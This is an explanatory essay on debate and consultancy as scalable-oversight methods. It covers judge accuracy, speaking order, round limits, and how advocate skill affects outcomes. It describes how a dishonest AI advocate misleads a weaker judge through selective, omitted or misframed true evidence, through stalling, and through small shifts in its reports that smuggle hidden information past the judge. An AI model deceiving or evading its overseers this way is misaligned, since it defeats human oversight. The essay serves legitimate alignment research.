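# Debate length, selective evidence and judge accuracy as AI advocates become more skilled

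## What are debate and consultancy, and what is predicted of them?

Debate and consultancy are procedures for getting dependable answers from experts when the person asking cannot check those answers. In debate, two equally able advocates argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. In consultancy, the judge hears only one advocate, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The advocates may be people or AI systems, and the judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Both procedures are part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people responsible for them. The name "debate" is also used for methods in which several models discuss a question in turn and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points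 out that those methods are meant to improve the models' own answers, whereas the debates discussed here are meant to inform a judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks that are increasingly hard for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate how to pick up a block, and a machine can learn by imitation. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip, but people can tell a good backflip from a bad one. On harder tasks, a person cannot judge the result even with an explanation, because its flaw is too subtle to notice. A second expert could point out the flaw, but that criticism may contain a mistake of its own, which someone must point out in turn. In debate, two opposed experts continue this exchange until the remaining point of dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

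### One question under each procedure

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and tested both on questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading-comprehension dataset that most later experiments also use. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, built the dataset from English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They had writers read each text in full and write questions with four options each. To find the hard questions, they gave five people 45 seconds each, enough to skim the text or search it for a phrase. A question counts as hard if most of the five got it wrong but readers with unlimited time got it right.

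Michael and colleagues used hard questions about old science-fiction stories. For each question, they kept the correct answer and the wrong option that earlier readers had most often named as the best distractor. The advocates read the story, but the judge never saw it. This information gap stands in for a gap in intelligence. Irving and colleagues had proposed the substitution because experimenters in 2018 had few systems that could outthink a person. Fiction suits the purpose, since general knowledge is almost no help to the judge with an invented plot.

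One of the stories, "The Cool War", follows a Soviet spy named Pashkov, and the question is why he sold small arms to the Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the distractor is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate, the judge read the question and both answers and started with even odds on each. The two debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns, and the judge could comment and ask questions between rounds. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted verbatim. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story and everything else was the debater's assertion.

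The honest side (the advocate for the correct answer, whatever their motives) opened with the arrest of two Cuban agents, who claimed that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The dishonest side quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer and asked both debaters for more evidence. In response, the honest debater produced the decisive passage, in which Pashkov steals an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. After three rounds the judge put 99% on the scapegoat answer and remarked that the other side had contested none of this evidence.

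In the consultancy, a judge faced the same question with a single consultant, who had been assigned the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's limits, to 1,500 characters and 500 of quotation, so that each round held as much text as a round of debate. The consultant relied on the same line about disturbance. The wary judge asked what a dishonest advocate would cite for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrest of the Cubans, called it a "tough sell", and left out both the claim of framing and the planted invoice. The judge then demanded the opening and closing lines of the story, which did not help. After eleven speeches, the judge gave the wrong answer a 60% probability and noted that some evidence might still be hidden. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts for their contrast, so the pair illustrates a mechanism but does not show how often it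 operates.

In both procedures the judge decided when to stop, and the judge's last stated probability was the verdict. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer and *t* the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving the charge for length aside, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. One who puts 99% on the right answer loses almost nothing, and one who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Under this rule judges do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The charge for each extra round stops them from prolonging the session until the advocates have quoted the whole story.

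Judge accuracy is the share of questions that the judge gets right. For consultancy, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, average it over sessions where the consultant is assigned the correct answer and sessions where the consultant is assigned the wrong one, so a judge who guesses gets 50% in both debate and consultancy. High accuracy means little if the judge already knew the answer, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) requires the judge's beliefs to be recorded before the debate begins. This problem is small with the hidden stories, because the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected.

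### Why a lone consultant stands in for RLHF

Michael and colleagues designed an advocate who argues for falsehoods half the time as the worst case of a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people score or rank a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, the training rewards whatever sounds right to them. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to echo a user's opinions, is an early and fairly mild example.

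Like a rater in RLHF, the judge in consultancy is a non-expert facing one expert whose word is not to be trusted. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, calls consultancy the stand-in for RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure after training, wherever a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

Consultancy resembles RLHF only in part. Any dishonesty RLHF produces is a by-product of training, whereas the experimenter in consultancy deliberately assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A model trained with RLHF may also be right far more than half the time. The even split makes consultancy comparable to debate by giving both the same starting odds, but it also fixes how much deception the judge faces. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024)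 relaxes this condition in open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

### The assumption behind debate

Adding a second advocate helps only if the honest one tends to win. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They do not claim to have proved this, and they say that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

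The Pashkov question shows why one might believe it. The opponent can refute the wrong answer by quoting a single passage that contradicts it, so its advocate needs a reading that fits every passage the opponent might quote. If refuting a lie is reliably easier than defending one, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues therefore hoped that training two copies of a model against each other would lead both to argue honestly. In their proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, which guarantees that one debater defends a false answer and lets them see whether it wins.

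Irving and colleagues name some of the ways the assumption can fail. A judge who already believes the falsehood may keep believing it whatever the opponent shows. A debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, which is why the definition of debate requires equally able advocates. The evidence that debaters reveal must also be genuine. For example, no debate can settle whether a coin came up heads if the coin stays covered. Khan and colleagues make the corresponding point about stories that the judge cannot read, where a dishonest debater could invent a different plot if there were no verified quotations. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the problem formally, starting from the observation that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer in some debates.

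### The prediction

From this assumption and the worry about lone advocates comes a prediction about length and skill. Michael and colleagues give reasons for all of it, but it consists of separate claims that could be true or false independently:

(a) The prospect of further rounds improves debate.

(b) More skilled debaters raise judge accuracy.

(c) More skilled consultants lower judge accuracy.

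Claim (a) concerns open-ended debate, which has no fixed number of rounds and which the judge ends when satisfied. The prospect of another reply is meant to deter debaters from making claims that could not survive one, and this could improve even the first speech of a debate that ends soon afterwards. Counting rounds is therefore an imperfect test of (a). Khan and colleagues, for example, fix the number of rounds in advance, so their debates can provide evidence about (b) but little about (a).

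Because both debaters improve together, claim (b) holds only if the same increase in skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one. Skill helps the honest debater overlook less evidence, but it also helps the dishonest debater tell better lies. This condition extends the lying-versus-refuting assumption to debaters who are becoming more skilled.

Claim (c) has a similar structure, and a little algebra brings it out. Let *h* be the share of correct assignments in which the consultant convinces the judge, and *d* the share of wrong assignments in which it does. The consultant's overall success rate is (*h* + *d*)/2. The judge is right when a correct consultant succeeds or a wrong one fails, so judge accuracy is

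(*h* + 1 − *d*)/2 = 1/2 + (*h* − *d*)/2.

The consultant's success depends on the sum of the two rates, and the judge's accuracy depends on the difference between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is 80% and *d* is 30%. The consultant then succeeds 55% of the time and the judge is 75% accurate. If practice lifts the rates to 90% and 60%, success rises to 75% and accuracy falls to 65%. If practice instead lifts them to 95% and 35%, accuracy rises to 80%. So (c) is an empirical prediction that skill adds more to the success of wrong answers than to the success of right ones, presumably because a lone advocate decides which evidence the judge sees. If the consultant always convinces the judge, however, accuracy is necessarily 50%.

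Two kinds of concealment with similar names could bear on these claims. Obscuring evidence means withholding, burying or misframing true evidence so that the judge misses what would decide the question, as the consultant did with Pashkov's invoice. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know contains an error, though neither can find it.

### What counts as skill

Claims (b) and (c) depend on how one defines a more skilled advocate. The usual measure is persuasiveness, which is how often an advocate gets the judge to choose its answer, right or wrong. Khan and colleagues favour it because it requires no answer key. They have two debaters argue a set of questions, swap sides so that neither benefits from having easier answers to defend, and count how often the judge picks each debater's answer. Two copies of the same debater would always split the wins evenly, so the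 two debaters must be different.

An advocate's persuasiveness, reasoning ability and knowledge of the source can vary separately. A fluent advocate may have missed the invoice in the stolen car, or a careful reader may have found it but explain it too badly for the judge to follow. Experiments also differ in which of these abilities they change. One of Khan and colleagues' methods draws many candidate arguments from the same model and keeps the one that another model, which cannot see the story, rates most persuasive. This leaves the advocate's reasoning ability and access to the text unchanged. Michael and colleagues compare human advocates with GPT-4. The two differ in nearly every way, including their readiness to argue for a falsehood, since developers had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest. Any of these differences could explain a change in judge accuracy between them.

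The advocate's advantage over the judge differs between experiments. In the hidden-story experiments, the advocate can read a story that the judge can't, and a well-chosen quotation can give the judge the information it needs. Kenton and colleagues add questions in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing is hidden from the judge but the judge is a weaker model than the advocate. A debater on these questions has no missing passage to reveal and has to find an argument that the judge can follow.

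## Why might a debate with no fixed end keep debaters honest?

In a debate of fixed length, the last speaker can misdescribe the story, or quote a line without the next line that reverses its meaning, knowing that the judge will hear no correction. Michael and colleagues recommend debates of unbounded length so that no debater can count on having the last word. They suspect that the possibility of a reply made the arguments in their debates more reliable than those in earlier experiments on the same dataset, which allowed at most one refutation.

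One debater in these experiments has to defend a wrong answer, so the threat of a reply cannot make it honest about its conclusion, but it can discourage individual claims that the opponent could refute. If the dishonest debater drops all such claims, it should have less left to say than the honest one, and the judge should notice.

A known last speech can also encourage lying earlier in the debate. A sensible judge gives little weight to unsupported claims that the other side had no chance to answer. But the last speech may be a rebuttal, and if the judge discounts it, the previous speaker can lie more safely. Verified quotations limit this problem because the judge can rely on them whether or not anyone replies.

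### How much is the last word worth?

Irving and colleagues measured the advantage of moving last in a simple debate. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing four of its pixels to a judge, an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. One program won if the judge named the correct digit, and the other won if the judge named any wrong one. The honest program won 51% of games when it moved first, which gave the dishonest program the last pixel, and 68% when it moved second. In a second version, the dishonest program had to commit to one wrong digit before play began. The honest program then won 84% of games when it moved first and 87% when it moved second, so the order of play hardly mattered. All the pixels were genuine, so the last mover's advantage came entirely from choosing which evidence to show.

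*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* gives a mathematical model of debate in which the answer depends on a list of facts and each turn truthfully reveals one of them. Moving second is never a disadvantage in this model, because the second debater chooses with more information. This suggests testing a debate by swapping the speaking order. If the result changes a great deal, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

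Some judges favour the last speaker and others favour the first. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged 66 competitive debates between four teams and chose the team that spoke last in 56 of them. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar tendency in the older GPT-3.5. The human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) favoured the first speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If first impressions are that strong, a right of reply protects the judge less than the incentive argument assumes. Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, partly so that neither could frame the debate by speaking first.

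### A model of deterrence

A small model, made up for illustration and not taken from the literature, shows what deterrence requires. Suppose a lie adds *g* to a debater's chance of winning if it stands, and subtracts *c* if the opponent exposes it. The judge continues with probability *d*, and in that case the opponent refutes the lie with probability *r*. The lie therefore meets a refutation with probability *dr*, and it pays only when

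(1 − *dr*)*g* > *drc*,

which is the same as *dr* < *g*/(*g* + *c*). With *g* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.6, the right-hand side is one third. If *r* is 0.8, lying stops paying once *d* passes about 0.42, so the judge does not have to continue every time. In a speech that the debater knows to be the last, *d* is zero and any lie with something to gain pays.

In the model, another round deters lying only if the opponent is competent. With these numbers, if *r* is below one third, a debater still gains by lying even when the judge always continues the debate. The effect of debate length therefore depends partly on the debaters' skill.

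The penalty *c* depends on how the judge treats a debater caught lying. Irving and colleagues wanted such a debater to lose automatically. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest people misread stories, and asked judges only to say which answer they thought was correct. They scored each debater by log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, which penalizes exposure heavily when the judge starts at 50%. A lie that moves the judge from 50% to 80% gains 0.68 bits, while an exposure that drops the judge from 50% to 5% loses 3.32. With these numbers, lying lowers the debater's expected score once *dr* exceeds 0.17.

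A debater who is already losing has much less to lose by lying. From 10%, recovering to 50% gains 2.32 bits and falling to 5% loses only one, so the lie is worthwhile unless *dr* exceeds 0.70. Irving and colleagues foresaw this problem and compared it to Go, where a player who is behind starts a large fight because only a wide swing can save the game.

### The judge decides when to stop

The model's weakest assumption is that *d* is fixed. A judge is most likely to end the debate when convinced by the lie, so a more convincing lie is less likely to get a reply.

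Deterrence depends on how often the judge continues after being fooled. With *c* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.8 as before, a lie adds 0.6 to the debater's chance of winning if the judge believes it and nothing if the judge doubts it. If the judge believes the lie half the time, the average gain is still 0.3. When the judge continues half the time in either case, lying leaves the debater 0.06 worse off on average. If the judge instead continues in 10% of the cases where the lie worked and 90% of the cases where it did not, the overall chance of another round is still 50%, but lying leaves the debater about 0.04 better off.

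The judges' scoring rule, log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, determines when a judge who wants a high score should stop. The penalty for length gives the judge no reason to misreport a belief, because it is the same whatever probability the judge reports. If the judge's real probabilities are *q* and the reported ones are *p*, misreporting lowers the average score by the sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) over the answers, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

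Take a judge at 80%. Stopping there gives an expected score, before the charge, of

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72.

Suppose the judge's honest view is now 80%, and the judge thinks another round would move it to either 95% or 50%. The chances of those two outcomes must be two thirds and one third for them to average to 80%. The expected scores at 95% and 50% are −0.29 and −1, which give a weighted average of −0.52. Another round would therefore raise the expected score by about 0.20 bits, four times the penalty for holding it, so the judge should continue.

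The value of another round falls quickly as the judge becomes more confident. A judge at 90% who expects the next round to leave them at 95% or 80% would gain about 0.04 bits, less than the 0.05 needed to justify the round, and should stop. Above roughly 99.4%, no round is justified, because even certainty would add less than 0.05 bits.

All these calculations depend on the judge's beliefs, including beliefs about what the next round would reveal. If a lie leaves the judge 80% confident, the debate will probably continue, but if it raises that confidence to 99.5%, the judge will stop and will be following the rule correctly. Debaters can also see the judge's stated probability at each turn, so they can tell when one more argument might end the debate.

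Speaking order creates another asymmetry. After the opening statements, debater A speaks, then debater B, and the judge reads both speeches together. B can answer A in the same round, but A has to wait for another round, which happens only if the judge continues the debate. The threat of another round therefore matters more for B.

Irving and colleagues propose that a debate should end when one debater expects no further statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure. In their example, Alice and Bob advise the judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge may feel ready to decide. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement would change the judge's verdict, so if the debate ended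 when the judge felt sure, the result would depend on when that happened.

Michael and colleagues tried something close to this in their pilot, where the debaters took turns until both agreed to finish. Those debates often ended too early as well, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. Judges were also left with basic confusions that nobody knew to address. Letting the judge decide when to stop solved the problem of confusion, but some judges still ended the debate too early, either after one round or just after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round at both of those points. In the model, this sets *d* to 1 for any lie that changes the judge's preferred answer, though a lie that only strengthens an existing preference could still end the debate.

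Stopping a debate early is provably safe under some conditions. If the arguments are independent pieces of evidence and each debater presents them from strongest to weakest, no later argument can be stronger than the last one from the same side. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, the judge can therefore multiply the strength of the losing side's latest argument by the number of rounds left, and stop if the total could not change the verdict. This calculation needs a known maximum number of rounds, which an open-ended debate does not have.

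### Why length has to cost something

Michael and colleagues lower the judge's score for each extra round. Without this penalty, a cautious judge could wait until the debaters had quoted the whole story, and the experiment would only test reading comprehension. The stories in their sample average 27,700 characters, and the two debaters together can quote 500 characters per round, or about 1.8% of an average story, so revealing everything would take about 55 rounds. A judge who starts at even odds can gain at most one bit, and the penalty for 20 extra rounds cancels that gain. Planning to read the whole story would therefore score worse than guessing at the start. They do not penalize the debaters, because a penalized debater who expected to lose might argue badly to lose sooner.

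The charge also reflects a real constraint, since human supervisors have limited time. But any limit on how long the judge will listen gives the dishonest debater something to exploit. In the model from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suppose an answer is correct only if every fact in a long list holds. The honest debater has to reveal the facts one at a time, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid mentioning them. If each debater gets as many turns as there are relevant facts, either one can settle the question alone, but with one turn fewer, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

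A dishonest debater can also stall by raising one plausible problem after another, each of which takes the honest side at least a full turn to answer, until the judge gives up and goes with a first impression. More rounds help only if the honest side can answer problems faster than the other side can raise them.

Long debates can cause problems in more formal settings too. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) analyses a type of debate in which a dishonest prover makes a false claim and a random spot check may miss it. If the opponent continues after a miss, the round may never end, so the protocol lets the opponent abandon a compromised round. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater who wins honestly but has a second purpose. At each step the debater reports a probability, and the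 judge tolerates small inaccuracies. The debater can shift its reports slightly up or down to convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when every report is accurate enough to pass and the verdict is correct.

### Rounds and complexity classes

Irving and colleagues give a mathematical reason for more rounds. They replace the judge with an algorithm, *H*, that reads the question and the debate and returns yes or no. *H* must be fast, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, *H* can settle the questions in the complexity class P, which are those a fast algorithm can answer.

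Now let one advocate, Alice, present a piece of evidence *x*. The answer is yes if there exists an *x* that *H* accepts, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). This gives the class NP, questions whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. If Bob may reply with *y*, Alice needs evidence that survives every reply, so the formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∀ means "for all". Each further statement adds another step of the same kind:

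∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …).

Each fixed number of statements corresponds to one level of the polynomial hierarchy in complexity theory. If the number can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A weak judge can settle a dispute over a large count by checking a single number. Suppose Alice misstates how many primes there are below about a million. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her false total, at least one of them is false, and Bob picks out a false one. Alice then splits that half in two, and they continue, ignoring the halves Bob didn't challenge. After about 20 splits they are arguing over one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

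Unlike the incentive argument, this theorem allows each debate to have a known last statement, though larger questions require longer debates. The last statement does no harm because by then the dispute is simple enough for the judge to check. The threat of another round matters when the judge cannot check the final claim, for example when two debaters offer rival readings of the same genuine quotation.

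The theorem also assumes optimal play and a reliable judge. Alice and Bob must find the best move at every step, however much computation that takes, but a real debater may miss a flaw that would have won the debate. Irving and colleagues say their complexity results are only analogies, and describe the hope that nearly optimal debaters would still be honest as "far from a solid argument". Their judge, *H*, gives the right verdict on any transcript, however long or cleverly written. A person might follow only a few statements at a time, or might change sides with every speech. They regard constant switching as a sign that debate is failing, which experimenters can detect by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate. The theorem therefore does not imply that one more round will help a particular judge, and in Khan and colleagues' experiments extra rounds did not improve debate.

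### How much of the debate must the judge read?

Penalizing each round assumes that a longer debate takes the judge more work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge's work from the debate's length. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the transcript and the question together, that a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict. The transcript can be far longer than that.

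Their main technique is cross-examination. Picture a computation as a circuit of *m* simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other names a single gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then the gate's claimed output and two inputs, for a total of

log₂ *m* + 3.

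A circuit with a million gates therefore needs about 23 bits. The same method works on a debate. After both sides have argued, one writes out every step of the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and the other points to an error in it.

With this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. They also show that this number can't be reduced much. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach at most 2^*k* different places, so if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits on such questions.

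In the paper's example, a million-bit question takes around 20 queries, which fits a circuit about as large as the question. If the circuit's size were the square of the question's length, the formula would give about 43, which is still tiny. If such savings carried over to real arguments, a judge could allow a long debate without reading most of it and still check any step that a debater's opponent disputed.

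The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know the length of the debate in advance, and that the judge checks a gate without error. The hidden-story debates do not meet these conditions. A person who checks whether a conclusion follows from a passage needs the surrounding context, which is much more than three bits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026) moves closer to that situation by counting queries to human judgements. For questions that break down into smaller ones in a sufficiently stable way, Li designs a protocol and proves that no other protocol that uses those judgements only as a black box can beat it on any instance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between actual language models show the same logarithmic growth in the judge's work.

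## Why might a more skilled lone advocate leave the judge worse off?

A consultant can mislead the judge without saying anything false. In the hidden-story experiments, the software stops a consultant from inventing quotations, but the consultant still chooses which lines the judge sees and how to describe them. As the consultant gets better at choosing, the verified quotations protect the judge less.

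### How true quotations mislead

The simplest method is omission. The consultant in the Pashkov session never mentioned the planted invoice, and nothing it quoted suggested that one existed. A judge can hardly ask for a passage without some idea of what it contains. *Strategic Argumentation* gives everyday examples: an academic who would never fabricate results may still present them selectively, and a journalist may leave out unfavourable information about a favourite candidate.

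A consultant can also quote the decisive passage where the judge is likely to overlook it. Human consultants in the experiments by Michael and colleagues quoted about 400 characters of new text per round for four rounds on average. This left the judge with some 1,600 characters of disconnected fragments, among which a line that damages the consultant's case is easy to miss.

An advocate misframes a quote by reproducing it accurately but misstating what it means. For example, Pashkov does say that he favours any disturbance, but he says it to the people he is about to frame. The line fits the right answer when read as a pretext, but supports the wrong one if the judge takes it as a sincere statement of policy.

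Judges did worse in consultancy than in debate even though human consultants quoted more of the story, revealing 5.8% on average against 3.5% for two human debaters together. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants quote more because their unsupported claims carry little weight, whereas a debater's claim gains credit when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. Judges' failure to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant contributed to 52% of their mistaken verdicts in consultancy.

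### How skill changes accuracy

Let *h* again be the consultant's success rate when its answer is right, and write *w* for its success rate when its answer is wrong. Persuasiveness *P* is the average of the two, and judge accuracy *A* is 1/2 + (*h* − *w*)/2. It follows that

*h* = *P* + *A* − 1/2 and *w* = *P* − *A* + 1/2,

so anyone who knows the two averages can work out both success rates. Since *h* cannot exceed 100% and *w* cannot fall below zero, accuracy can be no higher than 1 − |*P* − 1/2|. A consultant that wins 90% of its sessions leaves the judge at most 60% accurate. This ceiling follows from the even split between right and wrong assignments, whatever methods the consultant uses.

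Even well below the ceiling, there is reason to expect skill to raise *w* faster than *h*, as claim (c) requires. Because the story supports the right answer, even a clumsy consultant can usually find something to say for it, so *h* starts high and *w* has more room to rise. The results of Michael and colleagues fit this pattern. With GPT-4 as the consultant, *h* was 74% and *w* was 13%. With human consultants, *w* was 40%, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies an *h* of about 88% if right and wrong assignments were equally common. Replacing GPT-4 with people therefore added about 14 points to *h* and 27 to *w*. GPT-4's training to be honest may account for part of the difference in *w*.

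### A model of selective evidence

Selection alone can produce this pattern, as in this small model made up for illustration. Each relevant passage in a story independently favours the right answer with probability 0.7 and the wrong answer with probability 0.3. The consultant searches *n* of these passages and shows the judge three that favour its assigned answer, if it can find three. Every quotation is genuine, and the judge correctly sees which answer each one favours. Skill here means only the number of passages the consultant can search.

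If the judge treats the three passages as a random sample, each passage multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. Even odds then become (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and the judge is 93% confident.

A judge who allows for selection asks how easily the consultant could have found three such passages. If it searched 10, it would succeed 99.8% of the time with a right answer and 61.7% of the time with a wrong one. The judge's confidence should then be

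0.998/(0.998 + 0.617) = 62%.

If the consultant searched 20 passages, it would almost always succeed with a right answer and would succeed 96.5% of the time with a wrong one, so the judge's confidence should fall to 51%. The judge sees the same three passages in every case.

The table shows what happens to a judge who accepts the consultant's answer whenever three favourable passages appear and otherwise picks the other answer.

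| Passages searched | *h* | *w* | Persuasiveness | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 3% | 18.5% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 62% | 81% | 69% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 98% | 52% |

Persuasiveness rises with each row of the table, but accuracy rises and then falls. A consultant that can search only three passages often fails to support even a right answer, so some extra skill helps the judge. By 10 passages it almost never fails with a right answer, so searching more passages helps it almost only when its answer is wrong. In this model, claim (c) is false for weak consultants and true for strong ones. Khan and colleagues also widen a search when they draw many arguments and keep the most persuasive one, but they search over whole arguments instead of passages.

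### What the judge can ask for

A judge who suspects selection can demand more evidence, so questioning a consultant at length can help, just as extra rounds can help in a debate. Suppose the consultant can search 20 passages and the judge insists on eight favourable ones. A consultant defending a right answer can meet this demand 99.9% of the time, compared with 23% for a wrong answer. Eight passages therefore justify about 81% confidence in the answer, up from 51% with three, and a judge who rejects any answer with fewer than eight is right 89% of the time. Demanding 10 or 11 passages works best in this case, giving 97% accuracy, the same as reading all 20.

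To decide how many favourable passages to demand, the judge needs to know how many passages the consultant could search. Suppose the judge demands eight. A consultant that can search only 10 passages finds eight favourable ones for a right answer 38% of the time, so the judge rejects many right answers and accuracy is 69%. A consultant that can search 40 finds eight for a wrong answer 94% of the time, and accuracy is 53%. If judges keep the same standard while consultants improve, they will eventually do little better than guessing.

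The model also leaves out the burden of supplying evidence and of waiting for it. Honryo's *Essays on Communication in Game Theory* studies a sender who reveals favourable evidence one piece at a time, which is burdensome, to a decision-maker who loses by delaying. The sender chooses when to give up, and the decision-maker chooses when to decide. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone, both must act partly at random. Requiring a fixed eight passages simplifies that contest. It also helps little when one passage settles the question, because a consultant could supply eight lines about Cuban sabotage without quoting the invoice.

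Another remedy is to stop the consultant from choosing the evidence. Three favourable passages drawn at random would justify 93% confidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* builds a review procedure on this idea, in which the judge accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks run by the judge. In its main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser tests requirements picked at random, so the model cannot steer the checks towards the parts of the schedule that work.

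Random checks find rare flaws slowly. If one requirement in 100 fails, each check has a 1% chance of exposing it, and the organiser needs about 300 checks to cut the chance of missing it to 5%. A random 250-character excerpt from an average QuALITY story in these experiments covers less than 1% of the text, so it would probably miss the invoice too.

### When silence gives the advocate away

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually with a seller in place of the consultant. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has *N* pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and he earns more when the buyer purchases more. If the buyer can tell when data is being withheld, the salesman reveals everything relevant in every equilibrium that Milgrom considers.

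To see why, suppose products have a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally common. If every salesman stayed silent, buyers would assume the average of 2.5, so salesmen with a 3 or a 4 would do better to reveal the quality. Buyers would then take silence to mean a 1 or a 2, an average of 1.5, so salesmen with a 2 would reveal it too. Only salesmen with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers could infer the quality from their silence.

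Milgrom's proof is shorter. A salesman never conceals data when the full truth would give the buyer a higher opinion of the product, so the buyer's estimate is never too low. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is also right on average. Since there are no low estimates to offset a high one, the estimate is never too high either, and the buyer is right every time.

Scepticism therefore protects a judge who knows what the advocate could have shown. Milgrom points out that the buyer in this model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A judge who cannot see the story has no way to verify that statement from an advocate.

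Limited attention weakens the result even when the buyer knows *N*. If the buyer can take in only *k* of the *N* items, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the *k* most favourable and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool. They compared the effect of selection with that of concealment, and their results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. In the passage model, the judge who sees three of the 20 passages and settles on 51% reasons as a sceptical buyer should. This judge avoids false confidence but learns almost nothing about the answer.

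Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer cannot verify *N* but does not work it out. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses this case and finds a nearly optimal strategy for the sender. The sender claims a state of the world that may be better than the real one, then shows a large enough body of data with the mix of results expected if the claim were true. Some of that data can be unfavourable, so a balanced-looking report may still be deceptive. In the passage model, a wrong answer has on average six of 20 passages in its favour. A consultant could show those six along with three contrary ones, roughly the mix that a right answer would produce. A judge who believed that these nine were the whole record would assign a 93% probability to the wrong answer.

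### When chosen evidence is better than random evidence

A judge who knows how hard an advocate searched can do more than avoid mistakes. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines whether an evaluator learns more from random observations or from the highest ones in a larger batch. One example is an exam in which the candidate chooses which questions to answer. In the simplest version, the evaluator sees one observation, equal to the candidate's true ability plus random noise. It is either a single random draw or the highest of *k* draws, and the evaluator knows *k*. Taking the highest inflates the result, but the evaluator can correct for the expected inflation. Which observation is more informative then depends on whether the remaining noise is more or less spread out than the noise in a single random draw.

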